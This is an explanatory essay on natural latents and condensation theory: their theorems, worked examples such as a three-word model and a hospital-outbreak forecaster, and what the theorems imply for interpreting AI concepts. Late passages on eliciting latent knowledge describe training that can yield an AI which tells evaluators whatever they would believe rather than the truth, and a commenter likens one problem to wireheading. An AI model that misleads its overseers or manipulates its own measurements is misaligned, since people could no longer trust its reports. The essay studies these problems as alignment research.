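| 100 minutes | practically 0 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 10,000 minutes | practically 0 | 2.65 | 88% |

After one minute the mouse is often still in the same place, so the room doesn't explain everything the two positions share. After a week it has probably changed rooms, and you can infer little about where it started from its later position. At intermediate times, the room is very nearly a natural latent, even though $C_{GK}$ is zero because the mouse could always have gone anywhere.

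A gas in a sealed, insulated container behaves like the mouse with an enormous number of places to sit. Chaos quickly erases the details of the molecules' motion but leaves their average energy. Wentworth and Lorell give this average energy as the natural latent between the gas's states at different times. If the insulation leaks, this holds only for observations far enough apart in time for the details to be lost and close enough together for the energy to remain.

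## Does the result extend to a whole system of concepts?

In the mouse example, a single latent accounted for almost everything the two positions shared. A world model has many latents, and most are relevant to only some of the data. A natural latent must be readable from every observable, so it can't represent something that only a few observables share.

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers models with many latents. Eisenstat's (2026) talk on the theory, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, starts from the observation that different neural networks learn representations that partly match one another and human concepts. The aim is to explain which features of the world and of the representations make this possible.

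### One latent for each group of observables

In an example from *Elementary condensation*, a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen at random from two for that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). To give the first two words something else in common, let a second coin decide whether they are in English or French, while the third is always in English. The words are the observables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and together they contain five bits: the topic, the language, and one bit for each word choice.

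A condensation has one latent $\Lambda_S$ for every non-empty group $S$ of observables, and $S$ is the latent's scope. Three observables therefore give seven latents, some of which may be constant. Here the topic has scope {1,2,3}, the language has scope {1,2}, and each word's remaining bit has only that word in its scope. The only requirement is that each observable is a function of the latents whose scope includes it.

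Many arrangements meet this requirement, so the theory also scores them. The review *Condensation* compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag, and the cost is the total length of the notebooks fetched. For a group $Q$ of observables, the conditioned score is

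$$\sigma(Q)=\sum_{S\cap Q\neq\varnothing}H(\Lambda_S\mid\Lambda_{\supsetneq S}),$$

where $\Lambda_{\supsetneq S}$ stands for the latents above $\Lambda_S$, meaning those whose scope contains $S$ and more. The condition is there because the clerk always fetches those notebooks too. A notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore assume the one on differential equations and needn't repeat it.

The score is never below $H(X_Q)$, because it is at least the joint entropy of the latents fetched, and those latents determine $X_Q$. A condensation is perfect if the score equals $H(X_Q)$ for every $Q$. The table compares the arrangement above with four others that use the same five bits. "Raw" stores each whole word under its own scope. "One block" puts everything in a single latent with scope {1,2,3}. "Wide language" gives the language scope {1,2,3}, and "narrow topic" gives the topic scope {2,3}, so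 the first word needs its own copy of the topic.

| Observables asked about | Entropy (bits) | Sorted | Raw | One block | Wide language | Narrow topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

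Only the sorted arrangement is perfect. The excess in the other columns splits into two parts. Writing $\Lambda_{[Q]}$ for all the latents fetched for $Q$,

$$\sigma(Q)-H(X_Q)=\big[\sigma(Q)-H(\Lambda_{[Q]})\big]+H(\Lambda_{[Q]}\mid X_Q).$$

The part in brackets corresponds to mediation error. It is information that latents share with each other but not through the latents above them, such as the topic, which each raw word contains. The last term corresponds to redundancy error. It is information the clerk fetches that the observables don't reveal, such as the language when the question is only about the third word. A condensation is perfect exactly when any single observable in a latent's scope determines that latent, and the latents depend on each other only through those above them.

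The raw arrangement does as well as the sorted one on single observables and worse only on joint questions. If guests asked one question at a time, a separate notebook for each question would be best, and the agent would have no reason to use shared concepts. The review calls this setup artificial because it assumes that guests ask several questions at once and that the agent fetches every notebook with a matching tag. It suggests weighing the effort of retrieval against the storage space needed instead, since separate notebooks repeat a lot of material.

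### What two perfect condensations share

**Theorem 5.** Let $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ be two perfect condensations of the same observables. For every scope $S$, the latent $\Lambda_S$ together with all the latents above it is a function of $\Lambda'_S$ together with all the latents above it, and vice versa.

(This is Theorem 5.15 in the original paper on condensation.)

Alice's group, $\Lambda_{\supseteq S}$, consists of her latent for the set of observables $S$ and the latents above it. The proof reuses the argument about two thermometers that always agree. Since Alice's condensation is perfect, each observable in $S$ determines her group. For two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ in $S$, Bob's latents relevant to $X_1$ determine $X_1$, and therefore Alice's group. His latents relevant to $X_2$ also determine her group. These two sets of latents are independent given the latents they have in common,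 so the common latents alone determine Alice's group. Repeating this step with each remaining observable in $S$ leaves only the latents whose scope contains all of $S$. These are Bob's group, which therefore determines Alice's.

In the example, Bob's top latent must be the topic or a relabelling of it, because no latent lies above it. His latent with scope {1,2}, together with the topic, must be equivalent to the language and the topic together. For a single word, each agent's group is equivalent to the word itself, so at the bottom level the theorem adds nothing beyond the fact that both agents are describing the same data.

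The individual latents need not match. Suppose Bob has the same topic latent as Alice, but his latent with scope {1,2} is 1 for English animals and French tools, and 0 for French animals and English tools. His condensation is also perfect, and scores the same as Alice's on every question. But this latent is independent of Alice's language latent, and we can only get the language from it if we also know the topic. So a translator has to translate the general concepts first, then use them to interpret the more specific ones.

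A stricter score doesn't solve this. The simple score uses the full entropy $H(\Lambda_S)$ of each latent, as if every notebook had to be readable on its own. Unlike the conditioned score, it would penalise Bob for keeping a second copy of the topic alongside the language. But his mixed latent contains one bit and is independent of the topic, so it is also perfect by the simple score.

The amount of information at each scope has to match, though. In a perfect condensation, each observable's entropy, and each group's, is a sum of terms $H(\Lambda_S\mid\Lambda_{\supsetneq S})$, and we can solve for the terms. With three observables, the entropy of the top latent is

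$$H(X_1)+H(X_2)+H(X_3)-H(X_1,X_2)-H(X_1,X_3)-H(X_2,X_3)+H(X_1,X_2,X_3).$$

For the three words, this is $8-12+5=1$ bit, which is the topic. Alice and Bob agree on the observables, so they get the same number for every scope, even where their latents are unrelated when taken alone.

### When information leaks into neighbouring latents

With small errors, we can replace the thermometer argument at each step with the inequality behind Theorem 1. If $S$ contains $k$ observables and no score exceeds its entropy by more than $\varepsilon$, for either agent, then

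$$H(\Lambda_{\supseteq S}\mid\Lambda'_{\supseteq S})\;\le\;(2k-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The bound includes one $\varepsilon$ for Alice's redundancy error on each of the $k$ observables and one for the dependence that Bob's latents leave unexplained at each of the $k-1$ steps, for a total of $(2k-1)\varepsilon$. This is $3\varepsilon$ for two observables, which matches Theorem 1 when both errors equal $\varepsilon$, and $1{,}999\,\varepsilon$ for a thousand.

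Large scopes have a worse problem than this factor. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails, with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. The observables are 1,000 single flips. Alice's latent for the favoured side has all 1,000 flips as its scope. Bob's has only the first 999, and he stores the last flip separately. His score is never more than 0.03 bits above Alice's on any question, because one flip reveals so little about the coin. But Alice's latent for the full set of 1,000 flips contains one bit, while Bob's latent for that set is empty. He stores the bit in the latent for the first 999 flips instead. The bound does not rule out this mismatch, because a single flip leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the favoured side, which makes $\varepsilon$ very large.

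The approximate theorem (6.8 in the original paper) handles this by comparing Alice's group with a larger group of Bob's. One way to choose that group is to replace the single observables with patches $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$, each large enough to nearly determine Alice's latents. Bob's group $F$ then consists of every latent that is relevant to at least one observable in each patch, and

$$H(\Lambda_{\supseteq S}\mid\Lambda'_F)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(\Lambda_{\supseteq S}\mid X_{Q_j})\;+\;\delta,$$

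where $\delta$ adds up the unexplained dependence among Bob's latents over the $m-1$ steps. For the coin, take the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the patches. Each half leaves only about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about the favoured side. Bob's latent for the first 999 flips is relevant to both halves, so it belongs to $F$, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is about 0.00003 bits.

The larger group makes the location of the match less precise. A latent about flips 500 and 501 alone would also be in $F$, because it is relevant to both halves. We could exclude it by using ten patches of 100 flips, but each patch would leave about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, for a total of about 0.8 bits, which is most of the information in Alice's latent.

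Work from 2026 explores conditions under which single latents can still be paired off. One proposed condition, almost perfect condensation, is that we can nearly recover each latent, along with those above it, from any large enough part of its scope. A second is that no two scopes are nearly the same. If both hold, Alice's and Bob's latents should correspond one to one, again with each latent taken together with its context. Without the condition on scopes, each of Alice's latents is approximately a function of a small set of Bob's.

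A random walk shows why one of Alice's latents may only correspond to a small set of Bob's, rather than a single one. Suppose the observables are the walker's positions at successive times. Alice's top latent is the position at the middle time, her next two are the positions at the middle of each half, and so on. Bob does the same but cuts at slightly different times. Within each agent's hierarchy, the latents depend on each other only through those above them. None of Bob's latents has to match Alice's top one, but several of his positions from nearby times together narrow it down.

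Pictures have a similar problem. Suppose one latent describes the overall shape of a tree, another describes a branch, and the observables are the colours at scattered points. If an agent needs points on the branch to recover the tree's shape, the two latents may be impossible to separate. This would be less of a problem if the tree were much larger than its branches, since the agent could work out the tree's shape from the other points.

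### How natural latents fit in

Until March 2026, nobody had worked out the mathematical relation between condensation and natural latents. Going from a natural latent to a condensation is straightforward. Give the natural latent $\Lambda$ all the observables as its scope, store each observable under its own scope, and leave everything else empty. The score is then

$$\sigma(Q)=H(\Lambda)+\sum_{i\in Q}H(X_i\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;H(\Lambda)+H(X_Q\mid\Lambda)+\varepsilon_{med}\;\le\;H(X_Q)+\varepsilon_{red}+\varepsilon_{med}.$$

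The first inequality uses mediation, and the second uses the fact that any observable in $Q$ nearly determines $\Lambda$. If both errors are at most $\varepsilon$, the score is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the entropy.

The isomorphism of two exact natural latents is therefore a special case of Theorem 5. Each latent becomes the top of its own perfect condensation. Nothing is above the top, so the theorem implies that each latent is a function of the other.

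The reverse construction, which starts from a condensation, gives only a **weak natural latent**. This is a mediator that meets only the looser redundancy condition, so we can still recover it after losing any one observable. We build it by choosing any set of observables and combining every latent that is relevant to at least two of them. For the three words, the combined latent consists of the topic and the language. The words are independent given both, and any two words reveal both. But the third word alone doesn't reveal the language, so the combined latent isn't natural in the ordinary sense.

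If no score exceeds its entropy by more than $\varepsilon$, neither error of the weak natural latent exceeds $\varepsilon$. If a latent is relevant to two of the chosen observables and we lose one, it is still relevant to the other. The clerk would still fetch it, so the score on the remaining observables limits how uncertain it can be. The leftover latents are each relevant to only one of the chosen observables, and the score on the whole set limits how much they can depend on each other given the combined latent.

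We get an ordinary natural latent when the chosen observables have almost no structure that only some of them share. A pair always meets this condition, because anything two observables share is shared by both. The condensation of the three words therefore contains a natural latent for every pair. For the first two words it is the topic and the language, and for either of them with the third it is the topic alone. All three words together have no exact natural latent, because the topic doesn't explain the language that the first two share. Condensation can describe what the three words share exactly, and it also includes each word's private bit, which a natural latent leaves out.

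### Data that won't condense

Any data with an exact natural latent also have a perfect condensation, and so do some data without an exact natural latent, like the three words. But perfect condensations are rare. Each contains an exact natural latent for every pair of observables, so every pair must satisfy the existence condition that Wentworth and Lorell give. Even when every pair does, a perfect condensation may not exist. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let $X_3$ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Every pair is independent, so a constant is a natural latent for each pair. But the three observables contain only two bits in total, and the formula for the top latent's entropy gives $3-6+2=-1$ bit. Entropy can't be negative, so these data have no perfect condensation.

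The missing bit must appear in at least one of the scores. If we store each observable separately, answering the question about all three takes 3 bits instead of 2. If we store $X_1$ and $X_2$ and calculate $X_3$ from them, answering the question about $X_3$ alone takes 2 bits instead of 1. *Condensation* notes that, for this reason, some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect.

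Another version uses strings and program lengths, like the one for natural latents, but it has trouble with single coin flips. *Condensation and relevance* points out that one flip takes a whole bit to write down even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so storing the bias saves nothing. To fix this, we can join many flips into each observable, or let symbols take up different amounts of space so that a near-certain outcome takes almost none. The second fix keeps the flips separate, but nobody has fully worked out how it would fit into the theory.

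### Trying the score on neural networks

The theory describes a good condensation but gives no method for finding one. For natural latents, by contrast, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs a latent whose errors are within known limits of the best possible, so if its errors are large enough, no good natural latent exists.

*Elementary condensation* applied the score to candidate latents from small language models. A four-layer network trained on the original three-word data had learned the topic, and a weighted sum of its activations recovered it every time. The activations don't specify the topic's scope, so it has to be found separately. Measuring which words carry information about the topic gives the correct scope. Deleting the topic from the activations and checking which predictions get worse gives {2,3}, the "narrow topic" mistake in the table, because the network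 has no information about the topic when it predicts the first word.

The main experiments compared two ways of extracting latents, with random directions as a control. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions in the activations so that only a few are active on any input, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven known yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder did better than PCA and got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better on the opening words of children's stories, but by a smaller margin. PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. With only four yes-or-no latents allowed, the autoencoder used each to detect a single word, while PCA divided the list into broad groups, which captured more information about which word it was.

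On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing the raw words. The observables were the word positions, and there is no reason for the fourth and ninth words of a random passage to have a fixed relationship. Dividing the text into phrases or clauses might work better. Condensation, like the theory of natural latents, leaves the choice of observables to the agents.

These experiments show that the score can distinguish better sets of latents from worse ones, but they don't test whether two good sets agree. *Elementary condensation* proposes testing this directly by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best latents contain the same information at the same scopes.

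## What do the theorems guarantee about concepts passing between minds?

Wentworth and Lorell propose three uses for the theorems. Speakers could use them to choose words that mean the same thing to different people, or to a person and an AI. Scientists could use them to check whether a concept is likely to survive the next change of theory. The theorems might also help explain why different minds arrive at the same concept. The claims about words and science are both conditional, beginning with "Insofar as", and most of the difficulty is in the conditions.

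### Words, theories and convergence

A bicycle's colour is a redund over small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any one patch is enough to work out the colour. If two people make the same predictions about the patches, and each has a latent that explains why the patches match, then the colour is a function of each person's latent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise speakers to look for parts of the world that have a natural latent and to attach words to those latents. The premises seem reasonable for everyday objects and people with similar eyesight.

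If two people have the same exact natural latent with $m$ possible values, they differ only in how they label the values, and $m-1$ well-chosen examples settle the labels. This may also be part of why a few examples can teach a word. The learner still has to find out which latent the speaker means and which parts of the world it is defined over, a problem Wentworth and Lorell leave to the speakers.

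When one speaker is an AI, the premise about shared predictions is most plausible for models that learn by predicting human data. johnswentworth notes that a language model can produce text very similar to people's and still have completely different internals. The premise is least plausible where an AI forecasts much better than people do, which is also where people would most like to know what it has learned.

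The guarantee that a scientific concept survives a change of theory requires similar premises. The old theory must have predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory must have latents that explain all the interactions between them. Any natural latent over the two parts then carries into the new theory. Jupiter's mass is a good candidate. An astronomer can calculate it from the orbit of either Io or Callisto, and once we know the mass, the two orbits have little else in common. So a later theory that predicts both orbits and explains the connection between them must contain the mass somewhere, at least to the precision that either orbit allows.

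Scientists can partly check the first premise by testing the old theory's predictions. The second is a fair demand on a successor, since a theory that left the connection unexplained would be worse in that respect than the one it replaced. But only the variable's value is sure to carry over. In Newton's physics, a system's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. This isn't exactly true in relativity, so "mass" has a somewhat different role in the two theories even where the numbers agree. John Wentworth (2025) accepts a limit of this kind in *The Plan*, where he writes that we might learn from natural latents which variables should appear in high-level laws, but not much about the laws themselves.

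The argument about convergence is less formal, and Wentworth and Lorell say it wasn't the paper's main focus. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel has a reason to store it. It is also the largest redund, so a system that must cope with losing any single input has a reason to track it. These are reasons to look for natural latents in minds under such pressures, but the theorems start from latents that two agents already have, so they do not show that any mind uses natural latents. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* separates guarantees of translation from the questions of what makes some environmental variables useful to almost any agent and how training shapes a mind's internal structure. Ideally, research on all three would arrive at the same concepts.

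### Two hospitals and an outbreak

Let Alice be a doctor who monitors infectious disease in a region, and let a forecasting model take Bob's place. Both predict the weekly records of two hospitals, which list each patient's age and diagnosis but no dates. $X_1$ is one hospital's records and $X_2$ is the other's. Alice's latent is whether an influenza outbreak is under way. (All the figures are invented.)

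There is an outbreak in 20% of weeks, so her latent contains 0.72 bits. In 19 weeks out of 20, either hospital's records are enough to tell whether there is an outbreak. In the remaining week, an outbreak is as likely as not given those records. Her redundancy error is therefore small, at 0.05 bits.

Her mediation error is much larger, because the hospitals also share a season. Outbreaks occur in 36% of weeks in the winter half of the year and 4% of weeks in the summer half. Either hospital's records reveal the season, through falls on icy pavements or cases of heatstroke. Someone who knows only that there is no outbreak can still infer from one hospital's falls that the other has probably treated falls too. Alice's latent leaves 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the season, and both hospitals' records contain that information, so her mediation error is 0.87 bits, which is more than the information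 in her latent.

If the hospitals have nothing in common except the outbreak and the season, the possible latents compare as follows:

| Latent | Entropy (bits) | $\varepsilon_{med}$ (bits) | $\varepsilon_{red}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Season | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Outbreak and season together | 1.59 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Outbreak, if everyone already knows the season | 0.59 | 0 | 0.05 |

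In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell ask readers to find a detail that spoils one of the examples, then find the natural latent that allows for it. The last two rows of the table show two solutions to this kind of exercise. Alice can widen her latent to include the season, or she can treat the season as background information that she and the model both have from the calendar. The second solution works because every step in the proof of Theorem 1 still holds when we condition each term on the season. It also lets her keep her original concept. Wentworth expects ordinary concepts such as cars and trees to need similar conditioning, with several latents that are natural only given one another.

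The example would need more changes to fit real hospitals. A severe outbreak fills both hospitals and a mild one fills neither, so a yes-or-no latent omits information they share, just as the 50 °C bit did for the gas. Alice could record the size of the outbreak in broad categories, but the size would then also have to be clear from each hospital's data.

Alice can still read her original concept out of the model, because Theorem 1's bound in that direction depends only on her redundancy errors and the model's mediation error. If the model's latents mediate exactly, they leave at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether there is an outbreak, and the best guess from them is wrong in at most 5% of weeks. The shared season matters when predicting the model's latent from Alice's concept. If that latent is the outbreak and the season together, her concept leaves 0.87 bits of it unknown.

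The bound is weaker when the model's latents don't mediate. Suppose an analyst finds only a variable in the model that tracks the season. Its mediation error is 0.50 bits, so the bound on the uncertainty about the outbreak rises to 0.60 bits. The true uncertainty is 0.59 bits, so most of the original uncertainty remains. The analyst has to keep adding variables until, given those variables, one hospital's records no longer improve the model's prediction of the other's. johnswentworth gives the example of a neural network that predicts the rolls of a biased die. If some set of activations mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, it must encode the bias, possibly along with much else.

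A model that reads one hospital's records and then predicts the other's always contains such a set. Its prediction can depend on the first hospital only through what it carries forward, so everything it carries forward, taken together, is a mediator. In a large network, that could be millions of numbers. An analyst would prefer a short list, but no short list is guaranteed to mediate.

### A function that nobody can compute

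Low conditional entropy means that the model's latent contains the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it. A reader of *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* distinguishes possible translations from efficient ones, and compares the difference to badly organised code. Two programs can behave identically even if one is almost impossible to follow.

As an extreme case, suppose the model's latent contains the season, the product $N$ of two random 300-digit primes, and one more bit. This bit records whether there is an outbreak, but the model flips it if the 150th digit of the smaller prime is odd. The latent is an exact mediator, because it carries the same information as the outbreak, the season and an unrelated random number. It also determines the outbreak, since $N$ has only one pair of prime factors. So the conditional entropy is zero, but as far as anyone knows, Alice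 would have to factor $N$ to recover the outbreak from the latent, which would take impossibly long.

A reasonable reply is that even this contrived model must be able to undo its own scrambling, or it couldn't use the latent to predict anything. So, as we did with the gas, Alice can have the model generate one hospital's records from its latent and check whether they show an outbreak. She would be right about as often as if she had a real hospital's records, and this would take one run of the model plus the time to read the result.

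As before, someone must be able to run the model from its latent to the data, and many networks have no obvious place to set a high-level variable and generate the details from it. Wentworth lists a version of this problem among the main open problems in *The Plan*. A natural latent summarises what distant parts of a system share, but he doesn't know how to efficiently fill in the low-level details of even a small region from that summary.

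Alice might instead start from things that she and the model both already represent. In a review under *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader gives the example of two molecular simulations, one fast and one detailed. To switch between them, you copy the variables they share, probably the positions and velocities of the atoms, and infer the rest. The reader also describes explanation as building a new concept out of parts that both sides share. Alice would then describe an outbreak to the model in terms of fevers, test results and ages.

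### A catalogue instead of a concept

In the review, Wentworth and Lorell's reader also describes a problem unrelated to scrambling. An agent with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" and keep a complete catalogue of types of tree. It would still have all the information, and the theorems would still apply, but "tree" would no longer be a separate item in its model.

The forecasting model might do the same with influenza. It could track forty strains, each with its own rate of spread in every age group, and have no "outbreak" variable for an analyst to find. Anyone who had all these numbers could still work out whether an outbreak was under way, so the model satisfies the theorem.

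The reviewer thinks this is fine for communication but less so for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. When the model talks to Alice, it can compute the broad concept on demand. An analyst who wants to find the concept in the model, or to join the model to another one by hand, has to do that computation themselves. The reviewer suggests that a further assumption might guarantee that an agent stores every level of detail, or that interpretability may have to include some inference. Wentworth describes the general problem similarly: we can learn a lot from natural latents about what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. Condensation assigns each latent to a group of observables, which narrows the search, but it also allows different ways of encoding the information.

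### Different sensors and different divisions

A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that AIs can learn from variables that humans can't learn much from, and asks what happens when one mind has learned from everything the other has and more. The author replies that the theorem allows for this, because the agents only have to agree about some parts of the world.

That is right about what the agents learned in the past, but data that only one of them has today are harder to handle. Suppose the model receives daily measurements of virus in the sewage and Alice doesn't. They might agree about how hospital records behave in general but give different odds for next week's records because the model has seen a spike, in which case agreement on observables fails for that week.

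An exact translation still holds after the model updates on the sewage data. If the outbreak is a function of the model's latents in every possible case, it is still a function of them in the cases the data leave open. So Alice could use the model's extra data. If the observables are next week's records, her concept only has to be a redund over them, and the model's latents only have to mediate between them. The model can gather evidence about next week and update its beliefs about its own latents. Alice can then translate those beliefs into a probability of an outbreak before either hospital has any records, without seeing or understanding the sewage data.

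With an approximate translation, she should be more careful. An error rate of 5% is an average over all weeks. If a certain kind of news arrives in one week in ten, all of the errors could fall in those weeks, and the translation would then be wrong half the time when that news arrives. Alice would probably want the translation most in the unusual weeks, where the average guarantees the least. (This is separate from the problem of tiny mixtures, where the agents' general expectations differ to begin with.)

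The agents also have to divide the data the same way. Suppose the model sorts the records by type of illness instead of by hospital, so that $X_1$ is every respiratory case in the region and $X_2$ is every injury. The injuries reveal the season, but they leave 0.59 of the outbreak's 0.72 bits unknown. If the respiratory cases also reveal the season, perhaps through hay fever, the natural latent over this division is the season. Alice's concept is no longer even a good redund, though neither the data nor anyone's predictions have changed.

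In this case, the disagreement is about how to divide records that both agents have. Alice can therefore propose a division by hospital and check whether the model has a mediator for it, even if the model would normally organise the records differently.

The reviewer's list of limitations includes the difficulty of finding observables in a continuous stream of data, and the requirement that both learners have the same or very similar low-level observations and the same beliefs about them. It also includes that Wentworth and Lorell seem to have had trouble building useful applications. According to *The Plan* (2024), they had spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics and had not produced anything notable. They wanted a simulator that could find its own summary variables, so that nobody would have to choose them and write code for each scale by hand. Several weeks is a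 short time for a problem like that, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory. But fluids are close to the gas example often used to explain the theory, and a success there would have been strong evidence for it.

### What the records don't settle

Suppose both hospitals install the same software, which mistakenly codes every cough as influenza. Their records now agree, but the common variable they reveal is "the records show influenza". If Alice and the model both know about the fault, the variable they can read off either hospital's records is no longer the one she cares about. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raises a similar worry, that tying latents to observables this way resembles known problems with deception and with "wireheading", where a system manipulates its measurements instead of the thing they measure.

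Alice could add observables that don't depend on the software, such as laboratory tests or pharmacy sales. But people care about many things that no ordinary observation settles, like whether a particular patient caught influenza in the hospital or before arriving. If neither hospital's records come close to determining the answer, it isn't a redund, and Theorem 1 gives Alice no useful guarantee, even though the model may represent the answer.

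Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly. In one of their examples, an AI receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. They have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't reward the AI for being right. They might train it on questions they can check and hope that it will be honest about the others too. But an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe does equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method accepts any sufficiently capable AI, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, the method may produce an AI that answers this way. This is true even if every evaluation during training was correct.

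They assume that the AI's model of the world has the same variables as the world itself, and explicitly set aside the case where the AI's model uses different ones. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own world model. Natural latents provide an answer when the shared data nearly determine the variable, because it then corresponds to a function of the AI's latents, whether or not the AI has a name for it. Natural latents don't provide an answer for sunshine or the patient's source of infection, because the shared data leave too much uncertainty about them.

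The impossibility result also applies only to training that depends on the AI's behaviour. Alice's method computes the translation from latents inside the model, so it works whether or not the model reports them. The method is therefore useful even for questions the records settle, provided someone can find the latents.

johnswentworth argues that human values are expressed in terms of latents in people's own world models, such as friends or good-looking trees, which people valued long before anyone knew of quantum fields. An AI needs to represent the same things to act on those values. A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that AIs will do so for concepts such as love and humour, which may be natural for minds built like ours but not for AIs.

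The theorem partly answers this objection. If two audiences' reactions to a joke both reveal how funny people find it, then an AI that predicts the reactions and explains why they match must contain that information, whether or not it has a sense of humour. But this doesn't answer the commenter's second objection, that people's values would change as they learned more and thought longer, in ways that may depend on how human minds work. Theorem 1 applies to observables that both agents already predict, which don't include the opinions people would hold after a thousand years of reflection.

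### Do different minds converge anyway?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Much of it concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models approach a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learned from images and others from text.

More recent measurements make this less clear. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose two networks represent each input by $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers respectively, all independent and on a standard scale. With $n$ inputs, the squared covariances between the two sets of numbers add up to

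$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

on average, where one might have expected roughly zero. Wider networks therefore look more alike. So do deeper ones, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a high score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a car, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards greater similarity in larger networks then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry. The networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in both their scale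 and what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

What it means for natural latents is even less clear, because the theory's conditions are about information rather than geometry, which is easier to measure. Two networks could both determine whether there is an outbreak and still arrange their inputs in unrelated ways, since Theorem 1 allows any function from one network's representation to the other's. Two networks could also give every input the same nearest neighbours without either having a latent that mediates between two parts of its data.

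Some critics accept that networks converge but attribute this to their training data. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for the wavelengths human eyes can see. Language models learn from what people chose to write. If both end up with a concept of a car, this may only reflect how people photograph and describe cars. On this view, which one critic developed at length in 2026, networks trained on quantum simulations or surveys of distant galaxies might settle on quantities with no counterpart among human concepts. Pooling all the data might not produce a single set of concepts either, because physical theories at different scales don't always connect smoothly. Even the temperature of a gas depends on a choice about which microscopic details to ignore.

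Wentworth replies, in effect, that the physics of the gas largely determines that choice. Chaos soon makes the details of the molecules' motion unpredictable, so an observer whose initial measurements were even slightly imprecise can predict the gas no better than someone who knows only its energy, volume and number of molecules. This limit applies to aliens and superintelligences as well as humans.

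The reply is convincing for observers who want to predict the gas as a whole, or chunks of it that are far enough apart, but it doesn't show that every observer will want to. An observer who followed a few neighbouring molecules for a billionth of a second would need other variables, and might never have a use for temperature. The theorems are compatible with this, because they apply only when two agents have observables in common. If the alien predicts the same two chunks of gas as Alice and accounts for what the chunks share, its latents must determine the temperature. The theorems give Alice no reason to expect the concept in an alien that has only predicted other things.
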